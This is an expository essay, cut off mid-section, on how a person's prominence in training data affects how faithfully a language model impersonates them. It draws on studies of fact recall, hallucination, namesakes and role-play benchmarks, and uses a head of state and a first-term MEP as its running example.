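# How a figure's prominence in training data affects how faithfully a language model impersonates them

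## What it takes for a language model to impersonate someone

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text is likely to continue. Developers train these models on enormous collections of human writing, and people use them to answer questions, draft letters and write software. People also ask them to impersonate someone, which researchers usually call role-play. A model told to speak as Julius Caesar, Hermione Granger or a sitting president will answer in the first person as that figure. Character.AI, a service for chatting with such characters, had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters, according to a May 2025 industry report cited by Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*.

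Many of those 18 million characters must be figures who appeared rarely or never in the model's training data, since there are not that many famous people. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes the imitation worse, and in which respects.

Take two politicians. One is a head of state with decades of interviews, biographies and hostile newspaper columns behind them. The other is a member of the European Parliament (an MEP) in a first term, with a page on the party website, a few speeches and perhaps a short Wikipedia article. The second kind is common: after the June 2024 elections the European Parliament counted 54% of its 720 members as newly elected. A user asks a model to play each politician and puts the same requests to both:

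- Where did you go to school? (a fact about their life)
- What do you think of the bill on driving licences? (a view on a bill)
- A voter has written to complain about late trains. What do you write back? (a reply in their own voice)

### From predicting text to playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* how a text predictor comes to play a character. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens $w_1 \ldots w_n$, it computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete.

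Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions on the training text. Although the procedure doesn't mention people, a model will better predict the next line of a thousand articles about a head of state if its weights encode that person's school, party and favourite phrases. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without being told in the prompt.

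A prompt gets the model to play a part by describing that part, sometimes adding a few lines of sample dialogue, and then giving the user's question. The most plausible continuation is whatever a person fitting that description would say next. Shanahan and colleagues trace the parts a model can play to its training text, which includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles. That text may contain the exchange the user wants, in which a journalist asks the head of state about school and gets an answer. It also contains thousands of politicians answering similar questions, but the MEP may not be among them.

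In most cases, the model will answer anyway. At each point in a conversation, it has a distribution of characters that would fit what has been said so far, so Shanahan and colleagues warn against picturing it as an actor who has studied one role in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a model is asked to think of an object, answers questions about it and then reveals it, regenerating the last reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, a model with no record of the MEP's schooling can name a different school when its reply is regenerated.

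### What the model recalls and what the prompt supplies

An imitation can therefore draw on two sources, the weights and the prompt. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, a system for playing characters from anime, novels and television, wrote the difference down. With a bare instruction to act like a character $R$, the model looks for the answer $a$ that maximises

$$P(a \mid s_R, q, \Theta)$$

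where $s_R$ is the instruction, $q$ the user's question and $\Theta$ the weights. Apart from the name and the title of the work, everything about $R$ has to come out of $\Theta$. If $\Theta$ holds little about $R$, they observed, the imitation often fails. Their remedy was to add a term:

$$P(a \mid s_R, D(q,R), q, \Theta)$$

Here $D(q,R)$ is a set of scenes from the original script that the system picks for their similarity to the question. Looking up passages this way when someone asks a question is called retrieval.

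The simpler and more common supplement is a profile, a description of the figure that is in the prompt from the start. It can be one line or several pages. In their survey of the field, *From Persona to Personalization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish descriptions of a figure (background, relationships, traits) from demonstrations, which are samples of the figure talking or acting. The distinction matters for the letter about the trains because a paragraph can describe someone as blunt and funny without containing a blunt or funny sentence. Developers can also change the model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset about the figure.

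In practice the sources mix, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting experiments. A name in a prompt cues whatever the model holds about its owner, so when the prompt gives the head of state's name and a good profile, a correct answer could have come from the profile or from the model's memory. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, object on this ground to the standard tests, which rely heavily on well-known fictional characters under their own names. A high score on these tests may reflect memory of the character more than general role-playing skill, and only that skill would carry over to a person the model doesn't know.

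### What counts as a faithful imitation

Fidelity is how closely the imitation matches the figure. It has several parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

To impersonate someone, a language model should first get facts about them right, such as their school, and should not show knowledge they could not have had. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls showing such knowledge "character hallucination" and gives the example of someone from ancient Rome who is asked about writing Python code and ought to be baffled. Some later models still make this error. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested 11 models with downloadable weights on 480 scenes in which a character misses some piece of information. Characters used the content of speech they could not hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although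 most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made the mistake.

Manner of speaking covers vocabulary, rhythm and verbal tics. Li and colleagues thought this was the easiest thing for a model to copy when given examples. But they found that a model's own habits of speech still appeared in its responses even when the prompt contained examples.

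Personality means lasting dispositions such as warmth or anxiety, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. Opinions are what the figure thinks about an issue. Decisions are what the figure does when forced to choose, and they can differ from the figure's opinions. An MEP may dislike the driving-licence bill but vote for it because their national party, which picks the candidates for the next election, wants it passed.

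Consistency is whether the imitation stays the same figure across questions, settings and turns of a conversation. It differs from fidelity, since a model that names the same wrong school every time is consistent but not faithful. The usual failure is inconsistency. Wang and colleagues describe personalities that drift or collapse in long conversations, and *ArcANE* (2026) lists as widely reported a gradual slide into generic replies, even when the character description is still in the prompt.

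*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between form and content. Form is the target's appearance and style, including their manner of speaking. Content is what they would say or do, which covers facts, opinions and decisions. Personality shows in both.

People are poor at telling whether an imitation matches what the person would say. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, took questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and had ChatGPT answer them in the role of the panellists who had faced them on air. They showed real and imitated answers to a representative sample of 948 British people. Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations (a medium-sized margin) when they saw one answer at a time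 and by 0.22 when they saw the two side by side. Yet they judged about half of the imitated answers dissimilar in content to what the person had said, and only about a third similar. Similarity in content had almost no bearing on how authentic an answer seemed.

ChatGPT's answers also differed in form from those of the real panellists. They used a wider vocabulary and more abstract nouns, and included phrases like "I think" far less often. These differences don't seem to have bothered the raters. The raters had some idea of who would say what, because they marked a real answer down when the researchers attached it to a random speaker, and the imitations met their expectations. Participants highly familiar with the speakers gave almost the same ratings as everyone else, but this subgroup was too small to settle whether people who know a politician well are harder to fool. An imitation that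 convinces an audience is therefore evidence of plausibility, but only weak evidence of fidelity.

### Prominence and training frequency

The head of state is more prominent than the MEP because far more text about them exists. But how well a model impersonates either should depend on training frequency, which is how often the figure appeared in the text that particular model trained on. Researchers can seldom count this. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), for example, had no access to their models' training data in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* and had to rely on the cut-off dates that developers announce. Researchers therefore estimate training frequency from public data, such as the number of views a figure's Wikipedia page gets.

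The estimate can be badly wrong, partly because of timing. Kreutner and colleagues used a Llama 3 model whose training text ended before mid-January 2024, so that text doesn't cover the parliamentary careers of people who entered the Parliament that summer, however many people look them up now. Language and region can also throw the estimate off. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT had little information about Li Yunlong, the army commander at the centre of the Chinese television drama *Drawing Sword*, although he is well known to a very large audience.

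The facts about a fictional character such as Hermione Granger are whatever the books state, so a model could in principle have read all of them. By contrast, most of a real head of state's life goes unrecorded, and they can change their mind after the training text ends. Some experiments use characters newly invented so that no model can have read about them. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares these "unknown" characters with "known" ones, whose traits are already encoded in the model's weights. The unknown characters provide a baseline of zero training frequency. But results for them may not hold for the MEP, because the model has a little text about the MEP to draw on, some of it out of date and some perhaps about a namesake.

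### Why the early work used famous figures

Research on role-play took off in 2023 and focused on characters with plenty of available material. Li and colleagues chose Haruhi Suzumiya, an anime heroine, as their first character partly because ChatGPT already had some knowledge of her. Their dataset covered 32 characters, largely from popular novels, shows and games, and they found scripts for several of these works online. They noted that many minor characters had too little dialogue readily available for training. Shao and colleagues chose Cleopatra, Voldemort, Spartacus, Hermione Granger, Newton, Caesar, Beethoven, Socrates and Martin Luther King, using Wikipedia pages as profiles where these existed. All nine are famous, so they reveal little about how well models impersonate obscure figures.

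Researchers reasonably started with well-known characters because it was convenient. Li Yunlong was an early exception, and the system's makers judged that it imitated him effectively when the prompt included scenes from the script. But researchers kept building profiles from text that was already plentiful, and *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists Wikipedia, social media and literary works among the usual sources. Unfamiliar characters were also hard to grade. Chen and colleagues point out that a model scoring the replies may have too little information about such a character, and that human graders who know the character well are hard to recruit. By 2024 they reported a growing trend towards original characters, whose material is written for the purpose, which solves the shortage of existing text.

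Few studies have tested how well language models impersonate obscure real people, which Peng and Chen attribute to the difficulty of collecting good data at scale. According to Jun and colleagues, earlier studies tested either known characters or unknown ones and used a different style of profile for each group, so the scores weren't comparable.

### What each answer requires

Many sources will have named the head of state's school, so a model can probably recall it. The MEP's school may appear in only one line of one web page. If the model did not retain that line, the gap is easy to fill by adding a sentence to the profile. Without that sentence, the model can say that it lacks the information or make something up.

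The first outcome has happened to a real newcomer, Mark Sewards, a Labour member of the British parliament. Min (2025) reported in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot* that Sewards launched an AI clone of himself so that constituents could reach him at any hour. He had won his seat only the year before, according to The Independent's *MP creates an AI version of himself*. The Nightly reports that when a Washington Post reporter asked the clone which issues mattered most to his constituents, it replied, "I don't have that information in my knowledge base." This reply was unhelpful but much better than an invented answer.

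Even a head of state may have said nothing about driving licences, so a model impersonating one in response to a bill on the subject has to reason from known positions to a new case. The public record of a member of the European Parliament (MEP) consists mainly of their party, political group, speeches in debates and roll-call votes, for which the Parliament publishes how each member voted. Kreutner and colleagues tested how well models can predict votes from such information. They gave models speeches from the debates on 47 proposals, asked them to vote as individual MEPs, and scored the predictions with a weighted F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Always predicting the most common vote scores 0.666. A small Llama model given only the MEP's name scored barely higher, at 0.681. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and a fuller set of attributes raised it to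 0.728.

The name alone helped little for most members, and adding their party provided most of the improvement the prompt could make. When the model reasoned in writing from names alone, it mentioned the correct European group at least once for 150 of 653 members. This is only a rough measure of what it could recall, since it may have known some groups without mentioning them and guessed others. Party is also a limited guide, because it predicts how members act when they follow the party line, while imitating a particular MEP is useful when that MEP departs from it.

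To write the letter about the trains in the politician's voice, the model needs examples of the politician's own words, either in its training data or in the prompt. Facts about the politician are of little use here. A head of state leaves thousands of pages of speeches and writing, although speechwriters will have drafted much of it. The MEP leaves a few short speeches, perhaps in a language the model handles poorly, and private correspondence that no training set contains. Without such examples, a model can still produce a courteous letter about late trains, but one that any politician might have signed. Including a dozen of the MEP's real letters in the prompt would probably improve the voice more than including a biography of any length.

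## How mentions in training text become knowledge of a person

The question about school is the easiest of the three requests to the two politicians to trace back to the training text, because it has one short answer. Suppose that text mentions the MEP's school once and the head of state's several thousand times. Each mention makes the school slightly more probable after the politician's name. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates and gradually decayed unless the fact came up again. A single mention early in a long training run probably has very little lasting effect.

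### Early findings on rare facts

Two papers documented the effect in real models in 2023. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues) found that models answered more accurately when the relevant fact appeared more often in the training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues) found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that retrieving relevant text helped when their memory failed.

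The models they tested are long out of date, but the pattern has held up. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked a large set of models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 models whose sizes are public, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had improved quickly on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it can't deduce the year a museum opened, so its weights have to store it. The same is true of the school an MEP attended. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name both the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist whose papers had 10 to 50 citations.

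### How many mentions, and how varied

Studies of commercial models can't show how many times a fact must be mentioned for a model to learn it, because researchers seldom have the training text and the test questions may have appeared in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and training small models only on their biographies. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

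In the basic version, every person had one biography, with the six facts always in the same order. The models memorised these texts almost perfectly, but when Allen-Zhu and Li asked direct questions, such as where someone had studied, only 9.7% of the answers were correct. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times also failed. Giving each person five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, raised accuracy to 96.6%.

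These researchers count "exposures", meaning appearances of a fact in any wording. Part 3.3 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), notes that one pass through Wikipedia might expose a model to the capital of the United States a thousand times, and one pass through a broad web crawl a million times. Part 3.3 used 1,000 exposures per fact and Part 4.1 (2025) used 100, but neither paper was trying to find the minimum number needed.

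In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and varied the number of exposures from 1 to 256. Models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in training. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100.

That range should not be applied to a commercial model, because Lu and Zhang's model had only about 42 million weights and larger models learn facts more readily. The range also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since training with 4-bit numbers took about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. The test was also easier than Allen-Zhu and Li's, because the model only had to finish a sentence of a kind it had seen in training. Still, mentions of the head of state's school would far exceed any threshold near this range, while a school that appears in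 one line of one web page would fall short.

The lack of variety in mentions of the MEP may be as much of a problem as their small number. If twenty websites copy the party's official biography, the model is trained on the same wording twenty times, whereas journalists have described the head of state's schooling in hundreds of ways.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that biographies of famous people can help a model recall facts about obscure ones. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left the original group's text unchanged. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the fine-tuning questions covered only celebrities. The model had apparently learned from the celebrity biographies to attach facts to names, and did this for the original group too. Replacing the celebrity biographies with general text did not have this effect, so the resemblance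 between the two sets of biographies mattered. An MEP's official biography reads much like those of better-known politicians, so a model's recall of it should benefit too. But the models in these experiments typically went through the biographies hundreds of times. The celebrity biographies made well-learned facts easier to retrieve, and this does not help with facts the model has barely seen.

### From the name to the answer

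To find where the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts about a person, such as their employer, from the model's internal state at successive points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, the employer classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned to associate the employer with all the earlier facts together, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve it. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

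Once a model has tied facts to a name, it recalls them in three steps. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) takes this account from 2023 work by Geva and colleagues. A model processes its prompt through a stack of layers. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers assemble attributes of Obama at the position of the name. The middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the next word will go. The upper layers then extract the attribute that completes the sentence, Honolulu.

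These steps can fail even when the weights hold the fact. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked a Llama 2 model for the same facts in several wordings. The model completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise with "mathematics", but when asked what his professional field was, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. For facts that the model got right in one wording and wrong in another, the right answer rose to the top of its internal ranking about 78% of the time with the wording that worked and 31% with the one that didn't. These failures were only slightly more common for less popular subjects. A model that fails to name the MEP's school may therefore still name it if the user rephrases the question, but only if it learned the fact in training.

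Cheang and colleagues examined how recall by name varies with the subject's prominence. They gave LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, 12,293 sentences to complete about people and other subjects. To find out how much an answer depended on the name, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how far the probabilities of the next word shifted. This gave them three groups of answers:

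- correct answers
- "associated hallucinations", which are wrong answers that depended on the name more than the average correct answer did (for example, that Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name)
- "unassociated hallucinations", which are wrong answers that depended on it less (for example, a plausible city for someone the model knows nothing about)

They then sorted the subjects into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views.

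| Type of answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |

For the least-viewed subjects, the name helped the model little, and it was mostly guessing. For the most-viewed subjects, it was right about half the time, and roughly three in ten of its errors came from something it had learned about the subject. So a model is more likely to get the head of state's school right, but when it is wrong, it may well name a place that has some real connection to them. The boundary between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, because the cut-off is an average and many correct answers must also fall below it.

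### Why a count of the name is too coarse

A head of state's name may appear in a million articles that don't mention their schooling. Li tested models on institutions and places. For the most prominent, which had Wikipedia articles in 16 or more languages, models were right 73% of the time when the question asked for a name and 47% when it asked for a year. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. Li concludes that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, and that fame helps models recall names much more than dates.

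In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. For each question, they recorded how well known the subject was, how well known the correct answer was, and how many Wikipedia articles mentioned both. They then calculated how strongly each measure was associated with accuracy, holding the other two constant.

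Co-occurrence, the number of articles mentioning both, was the best predictor overall. It came first for all six models on songs and for four of the six on films, though often by a small margin. The correlations were modest, at 0.39 or below. Ni and colleagues had no access to the training data, so the Wikipedia counts only approximate the counts in that data.

On basketball players, three of the models gave too few correct answers to analyse. Co-occurrence was the best predictor for only one of the remaining three, and for the other two it was how well known the player's birthplace was. Most players and their birthplaces appeared together in very few articles, so these models had little to learn from, and I would not take their correct answers as evidence that they knew about the player. A model that always guesses a big city will be right about players from big cities. Similarly, it could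 correctly name the school of an MEP from the capital by guessing the capital's best-known university.

Ni and colleagues also found that the same number of co-occurrences goes further when the subject has fewer other associations. They defined the specificity of a fact as

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{articles mentioning both subject and answer}}{\text{popularity of the subject}}$$

and compared questions with similar co-occurrence counts. Accuracy was higher where specificity was higher. This is one respect in which obscurity may help. If nearly every text about the MEP gives their party, a model may learn the party from fewer mentions than it would need for one fact among thousands about a head of state.

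### Impressions as well as facts

Training text also contains opinions about people. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) tested whether a model's representation of a name captures these opinions. They collected personality ratings of 226 public figures from 600 people, then fitted a linear formula to predict the ratings from the 12,288 numbers GPT-3 uses to represent each name. They always tested the formula on figures they had left out of the fitting.

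The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 for extraversion and up to 0.88 for openness, after correcting for noise in the ratings (0.70 to 0.80 without the correction). Some of this could come just from a person's likability and demographics, such as gender and age. With those controlled for, the correlations were still 0.53 to 0.70. Profession may explain part of what remained, since a model that associates a name with comedy can predict that people will rate that person as extraverted.

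The quality of a figure's predicted profile rose only slightly with fame, correlating at 0.16 with their Wikipedia page views. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) later had ChatGPT-4 rate the same 226 people directly on a questionnaire. Its ratings matched the human ratings about as well as the earlier predictions had, and the correlation with page views was 0.15.

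The sample came from the 300 most-viewed people in a database of 11,341, and the researchers dropped 74 whom too few raters recognised. The study therefore compares very famous people with extremely famous ones, so it doesn't show that prominence hardly matters for personality. Nor can it show what a model associates with the name of a first-term MEP. The ratings also measure reputation, which for a politician may differ a good deal from behaviour.

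### Namesakes and better-known rivals

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of their invented people a unique full name, but real people share names. If the MEP has the same name as a famous footballer, most of what the model learns to associate with that name will be about the footballer, and a prompt containing only the name may lead the model to imitate the wrong person.

Li's test of 345 computer scientists on 140 models offers some evidence that models are less likely to recognise people with ambiguous names. After controlling for citations, models recognised 44.6% of those with unusual names, but only 22.6% of those with common East Asian surnames or other ambiguous names. Eric Mitchell, a researcher known for a widely used training method, had a recognition rate of just 57%. Li notes that a film director and other professionals dominate web results for his name, although the question specified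 computer science, which should have ruled out the film director.

The true effect of sharing a name may be smaller than a factor of two. Li found that the citation database sometimes credited a researcher with the papers of a namesake in chemistry or medicine. Such errors make people with common names look more prominent than they are, and so make models look worse at recognising them. The recognition rate also doesn't distinguish descriptions of the namesake from answers of "I don't know".

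A tempting generalisation is that models simply default to whoever is more famous. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a version of this. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose between the two names. They model the pull of a candidate $k$ paired with a relation $t$, such as having won a particular prize, as

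$$\pi(k,t) = \pi(k)\,\pi(t \mid k)$$

The first factor is how common the candidate is in the training text, and the second is how often that relation comes up with that candidate. In all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, models chose wrongly less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, for example, erred on 17% of these questions and 34% of the others. If the first factor caused the errors, models should have erred more often on these questions.

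This is probably because a model has learned enough about a famous scientist to rule them out using the decisive fact. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to the second factor, strong associations between a scientist and a particular prize, post or field.

Ni and colleagues' results on wrong answers fit with this. The five smaller models they tested knew least about basketball players, and 69% to 79% of the wrong birthplaces those models gave were better known than the right one. For films and songs, the figure was between 44% and 64%, closer to an even split. Models seem to default to famous answers mainly when they know little about the subject.

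However, Hu and colleagues' scientists all had different names, and the prompt supplied both names. A model asked to play an MEP who shares a footballer's name gets one name and no list of candidates, so it has to work out from the rest of the prompt which person the user means. Stating the politician's office, country and party would help the model identify them, but it could still recall only what it had learned about them.

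## How the effect of prominence is measured

A model's imitation of a head of state may score higher than its imitation of a Member of the European Parliament because the training data contains more text about the head of state. But the model may also have been given a longer profile of the head of state, the questions about them may be easier, or the judge may know about only one of the two politicians. Studies of prominence differ mainly in how many of these other explanations they rule out.

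### Estimating how prominent a figure is

Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views, as did Cao and Kosinski. Page views are easy to collect, but they measure how many people look a figure up, which can differ a lot from how much text about them exists. A politician caught in a scandal last month may get more views than a long-dead minister who is the subject of many history books.

Article length comes closer to measuring how much text exists about a figure, but one devoted fan can write a long article about a minor character. Checking only whether an article exists is cruder, since it puts an MEP with a three-paragraph article in the same group as a head of state. People without an article may also appear in the training data, through party websites or local news.

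Many fictional characters have no article of their own, so researchers can rank them within their story instead. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected scripts for 1,152 storylines and compared characters by popularity within a story, such as the *How to Train Your Dragon* films. This holds the work's fame constant, but ranks from different stories aren't comparable, because the tenth most popular character in *Harry Potter* has probably been written about more than the hero of an obscure film.

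When a developer publishes a model's training text, researchers can count mentions of a figure directly. This is the closest measure of training frequency, but searching for a name also finds namesakes and misses references such as "she", "the prime minister" or a nickname. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *CoSER*, a dataset of scenes from novels, they had to link "Lord Snow" to Jon Snow to gather everything about him. A count also applies only to models trained on that text.

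The remaining option is to ask the model what it knows about the figure. This tests the same model that will do the impersonation, but a model can guess correctly, or fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. It also measures what the model learned, which depends on how often the figure appears in the training data but is not a direct measure of it. If the main experiment then tests facts about the same figures, the two sets of scores will almost certainly correlate strongly, because both tests measure nearly the same thing.

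### Five comparisons

**Ranking figures by popularity.** The simplest design checks whether fidelity falls as figures become less popular, as Sadeq and colleagues found for factual accuracy. It captures the whole difference a user would notice. However, popular characters also have more lines in the script, so a system that retrieves scenes will find more useful ones for them, and a fact-checker using the same script will find more evidence for their claims. Either effect would produce a gap between popular and obscure characters even if the model's training data contained nothing about any of them.

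Peng and Chen replaced the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder and kept the character, profile and questions the same. They put the name back into the replies before scoring, so the judge saw it in both conditions. Scores usually dropped without the name in the prompt, and the difference should reflect what the model recalls on seeing the name.

Peng and Chen replaced only the name of the character the model was playing with a placeholder, so Harry Potter's profile still listed Ron and Hermione as friends. A model could easily work out who the character was, which would make the measured effect of prominence too small. The placeholder could also make the effect too large, if a model plays a character more vaguely just because it is told the character is anonymous. An ordinary invented name would avoid this second problem, and asking the model to guess the character's identity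 would show how often it recognized the character.

Name removal is more informative when researchers repeat it for figures of different prominence. If $S$ is the average score, the quantity of interest is

$$(S_{\text{named}} - S_{\text{unnamed}})_{\text{famous}} - (S_{\text{named}} - S_{\text{unnamed}})_{\text{obscure}}$$

Replacing a figure's name with a placeholder should make the impersonation much less faithful if the figure is famous, but have almost no effect if the figure is obscure. Comparing the drop in faithfulness between the two groups cancels out any harm the placeholder does to both equally.

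*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared five known characters with five invented ones in each of two languages, English and Chinese, and found that the known ones generally scored higher. Its 7,181 test replies are plenty for measuring how models play these 20 characters. But five is a small sample of possible invented characters, and one dull or confusing profile could move a group's average.

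The known and new groups should have profiles of the same length, format and detail, and Jun and colleagues criticised earlier work for not matching them. Even matched profiles can describe different sorts of people. *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) used film characters as the known group and ordinary people, with biographies written by a language model, as the new one, so the groups differed in how dramatic they were as well as in how familiar.

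Models also tend to invent similar people. In *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models*, El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues (2025) found that a model kept producing the same profiles, and they built a separate generator to vary the traits. Stock characters may be unusually easy for a model to play, which would shrink the measured gap between prominent and invented figures.

One option is to test the model on characters from obscure works. These characters have human authors, so they can be as rich as famous ones, but few people have written about them. The main danger is that the training text includes the work itself, since a single copy of even an obscure novel may name its heroine a thousand times. Obscure works may also be worse written or belong to unusual genres.

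Leaving books out of fine-tuning does not ensure that a model is unfamiliar with them. Half of CoSER's 200 test conversations come from books left out in this way, but all 771 books in the dataset came from the top 1,000 on a list of the best books ever on Goodreads, a site for readers. The underlying models' original training data very probably included text about these books.

Another method is to give the model a figure's name alone, then add attributes, as Kreutner and colleagues did with members of the European Parliament (MEPs). This shows how much the name helps by itself and how much a description adds. But a model that has never read about an MEP called Virtanen can still guess from the name that they are Finnish, and so predict their votes a little better. An invented Finnish name would be a good control for this. The order in which attributes are added also matters. Party largely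 determines an MEP's European group, so whichever of the two is added first will appear to account for most of their combined effect.

In *CHARACTERBENCH*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested facts about celebrities by splitting each celebrity's profile in two. They gave the model only a short part that established who the person was and asked about facts in the withheld part, so a correct answer had to come from the model's weights or from a guess.

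### Counting supported claims

Factual precision is the share of claims in a reply that a trusted source supports:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the reply}}$$

Suppose a model playing the MEP introduces itself like this: "I grew up in a port town, where my mother taught and my father repaired ferries. I studied law at the national university and served on the town council for six years. I won my seat in 2024, I sit on the transport committee, and I travel to work by train."

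That makes ten claims: the town, the mother's job, the father's job, the subject, the university, the council, the six years, the 2024 election, the committee and the train. The official biography confirms the town, subject, university, council, election and committee, so the factual precision is 6/10, or 0.6.

The other four claims may still be true. The biography may mention the four years on the council but not the parents or the train. The head of state's biographers will have recorded what both parents did, so equally true claims about those parents would count as supported. Thin sources can therefore create a gap in scores between famous and obscure figures even when the imitations are equally accurate.

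A model can also get a high score by saying little. "I studied law and won my seat in 2024" has a factual precision of 1.0. Sadeq and colleagues therefore also counted the supported facts in each reply, which would be six for the longer introduction and two for the shorter one. The two measures can rank models differently. On questions designed to trick characters into discussing other stories, GPT-3.5 had a higher precision than Llama-3-8B (0.61 versus 0.50) but averaged fewer supported facts per reply (3.8 versus 5.0).

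### Ratings by models

Factual precision doesn't cover manner or personality, so many researchers have another language model rate the replies. In *PersonaGym*, Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write 200 personas and 10,000 questions suited to them. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B each scored every answer from 1 to 5, using written guidelines with a sample answer for each score, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Correlations with human ratings on individual tasks ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, depending on the task and the model.

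Eight of the ten models that Samuel and colleagues tested on PersonaGym had overall scores between 4.36 and 4.51. GPT-4.1 tied with the much weaker Llama-3-8B at 4.49. A test that gives these two models the same score could easily miss a modest effect of prominence. PersonaGym also compares replies with a description of the persona, not with a person's actual behaviour. As *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, a model can keep up a persona's voice without predicting the persona's decisions.

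In CoSER's test, one model plays every character in a scene from a novel, and the judge then compares the result with the original dialogue. Instead of choosing a score directly, the judge lists flaws and gives each a severity $v$ from 1 to 5. For a conversation of $T$ turns, the score is

$$100 - 5\sum v + 1.5\,T$$

The last term compensates for longer conversations having more room for flaws. A 12-turn conversation with flaws of severity 2, 3 and 4 would score $100 - 45 + 18 = 73$. The judge scores each of four qualities this way, including fidelity to the character and consistency with the original storyline.

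Comparing replies with the original scene gives the judge a definite standard, but it may reward recitation. A model that remembers a famous scene can reproduce it without knowing how the character would act in a new one. CoSER scores from different papers are also not always comparable. *ACTOR* (2026) did not compare its scores directly with the original ones because it used a newer judge, GPT-5.6-Luna.

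CharacterEval, a Chinese test with 77 fictional characters, scores replies from 1 to 5 using a reward model, which is trained on human ratings to predict the score a person would give. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that this reward model matched human judgment better than GPT-4 did, but that reward models in general transfer poorly and often need separate training for each type of character. A reward model trained on ratings of well-known characters may therefore be less reliable for obscure ones. For CharacterBench, Zhou and colleagues trained their judge on a wider range of 3,956 characters, including friends and colleagues as well as celebrities.

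### Win rates, and how the scale can reverse a gap

A judge can also compare two replies and pick the better one. Peng and Chen did this with RoleAgentBench, a set of characters from Chinese and English scripts. They gave GPT-4o-mini the character's profile and a reference answer, and it chose between a reply written with the character's name and one written without it. Because judges can favour whichever reply comes first, Peng and Chen ran each comparison in both orders. A reply won only if it was chosen both times, and one choice each counted as a tie.

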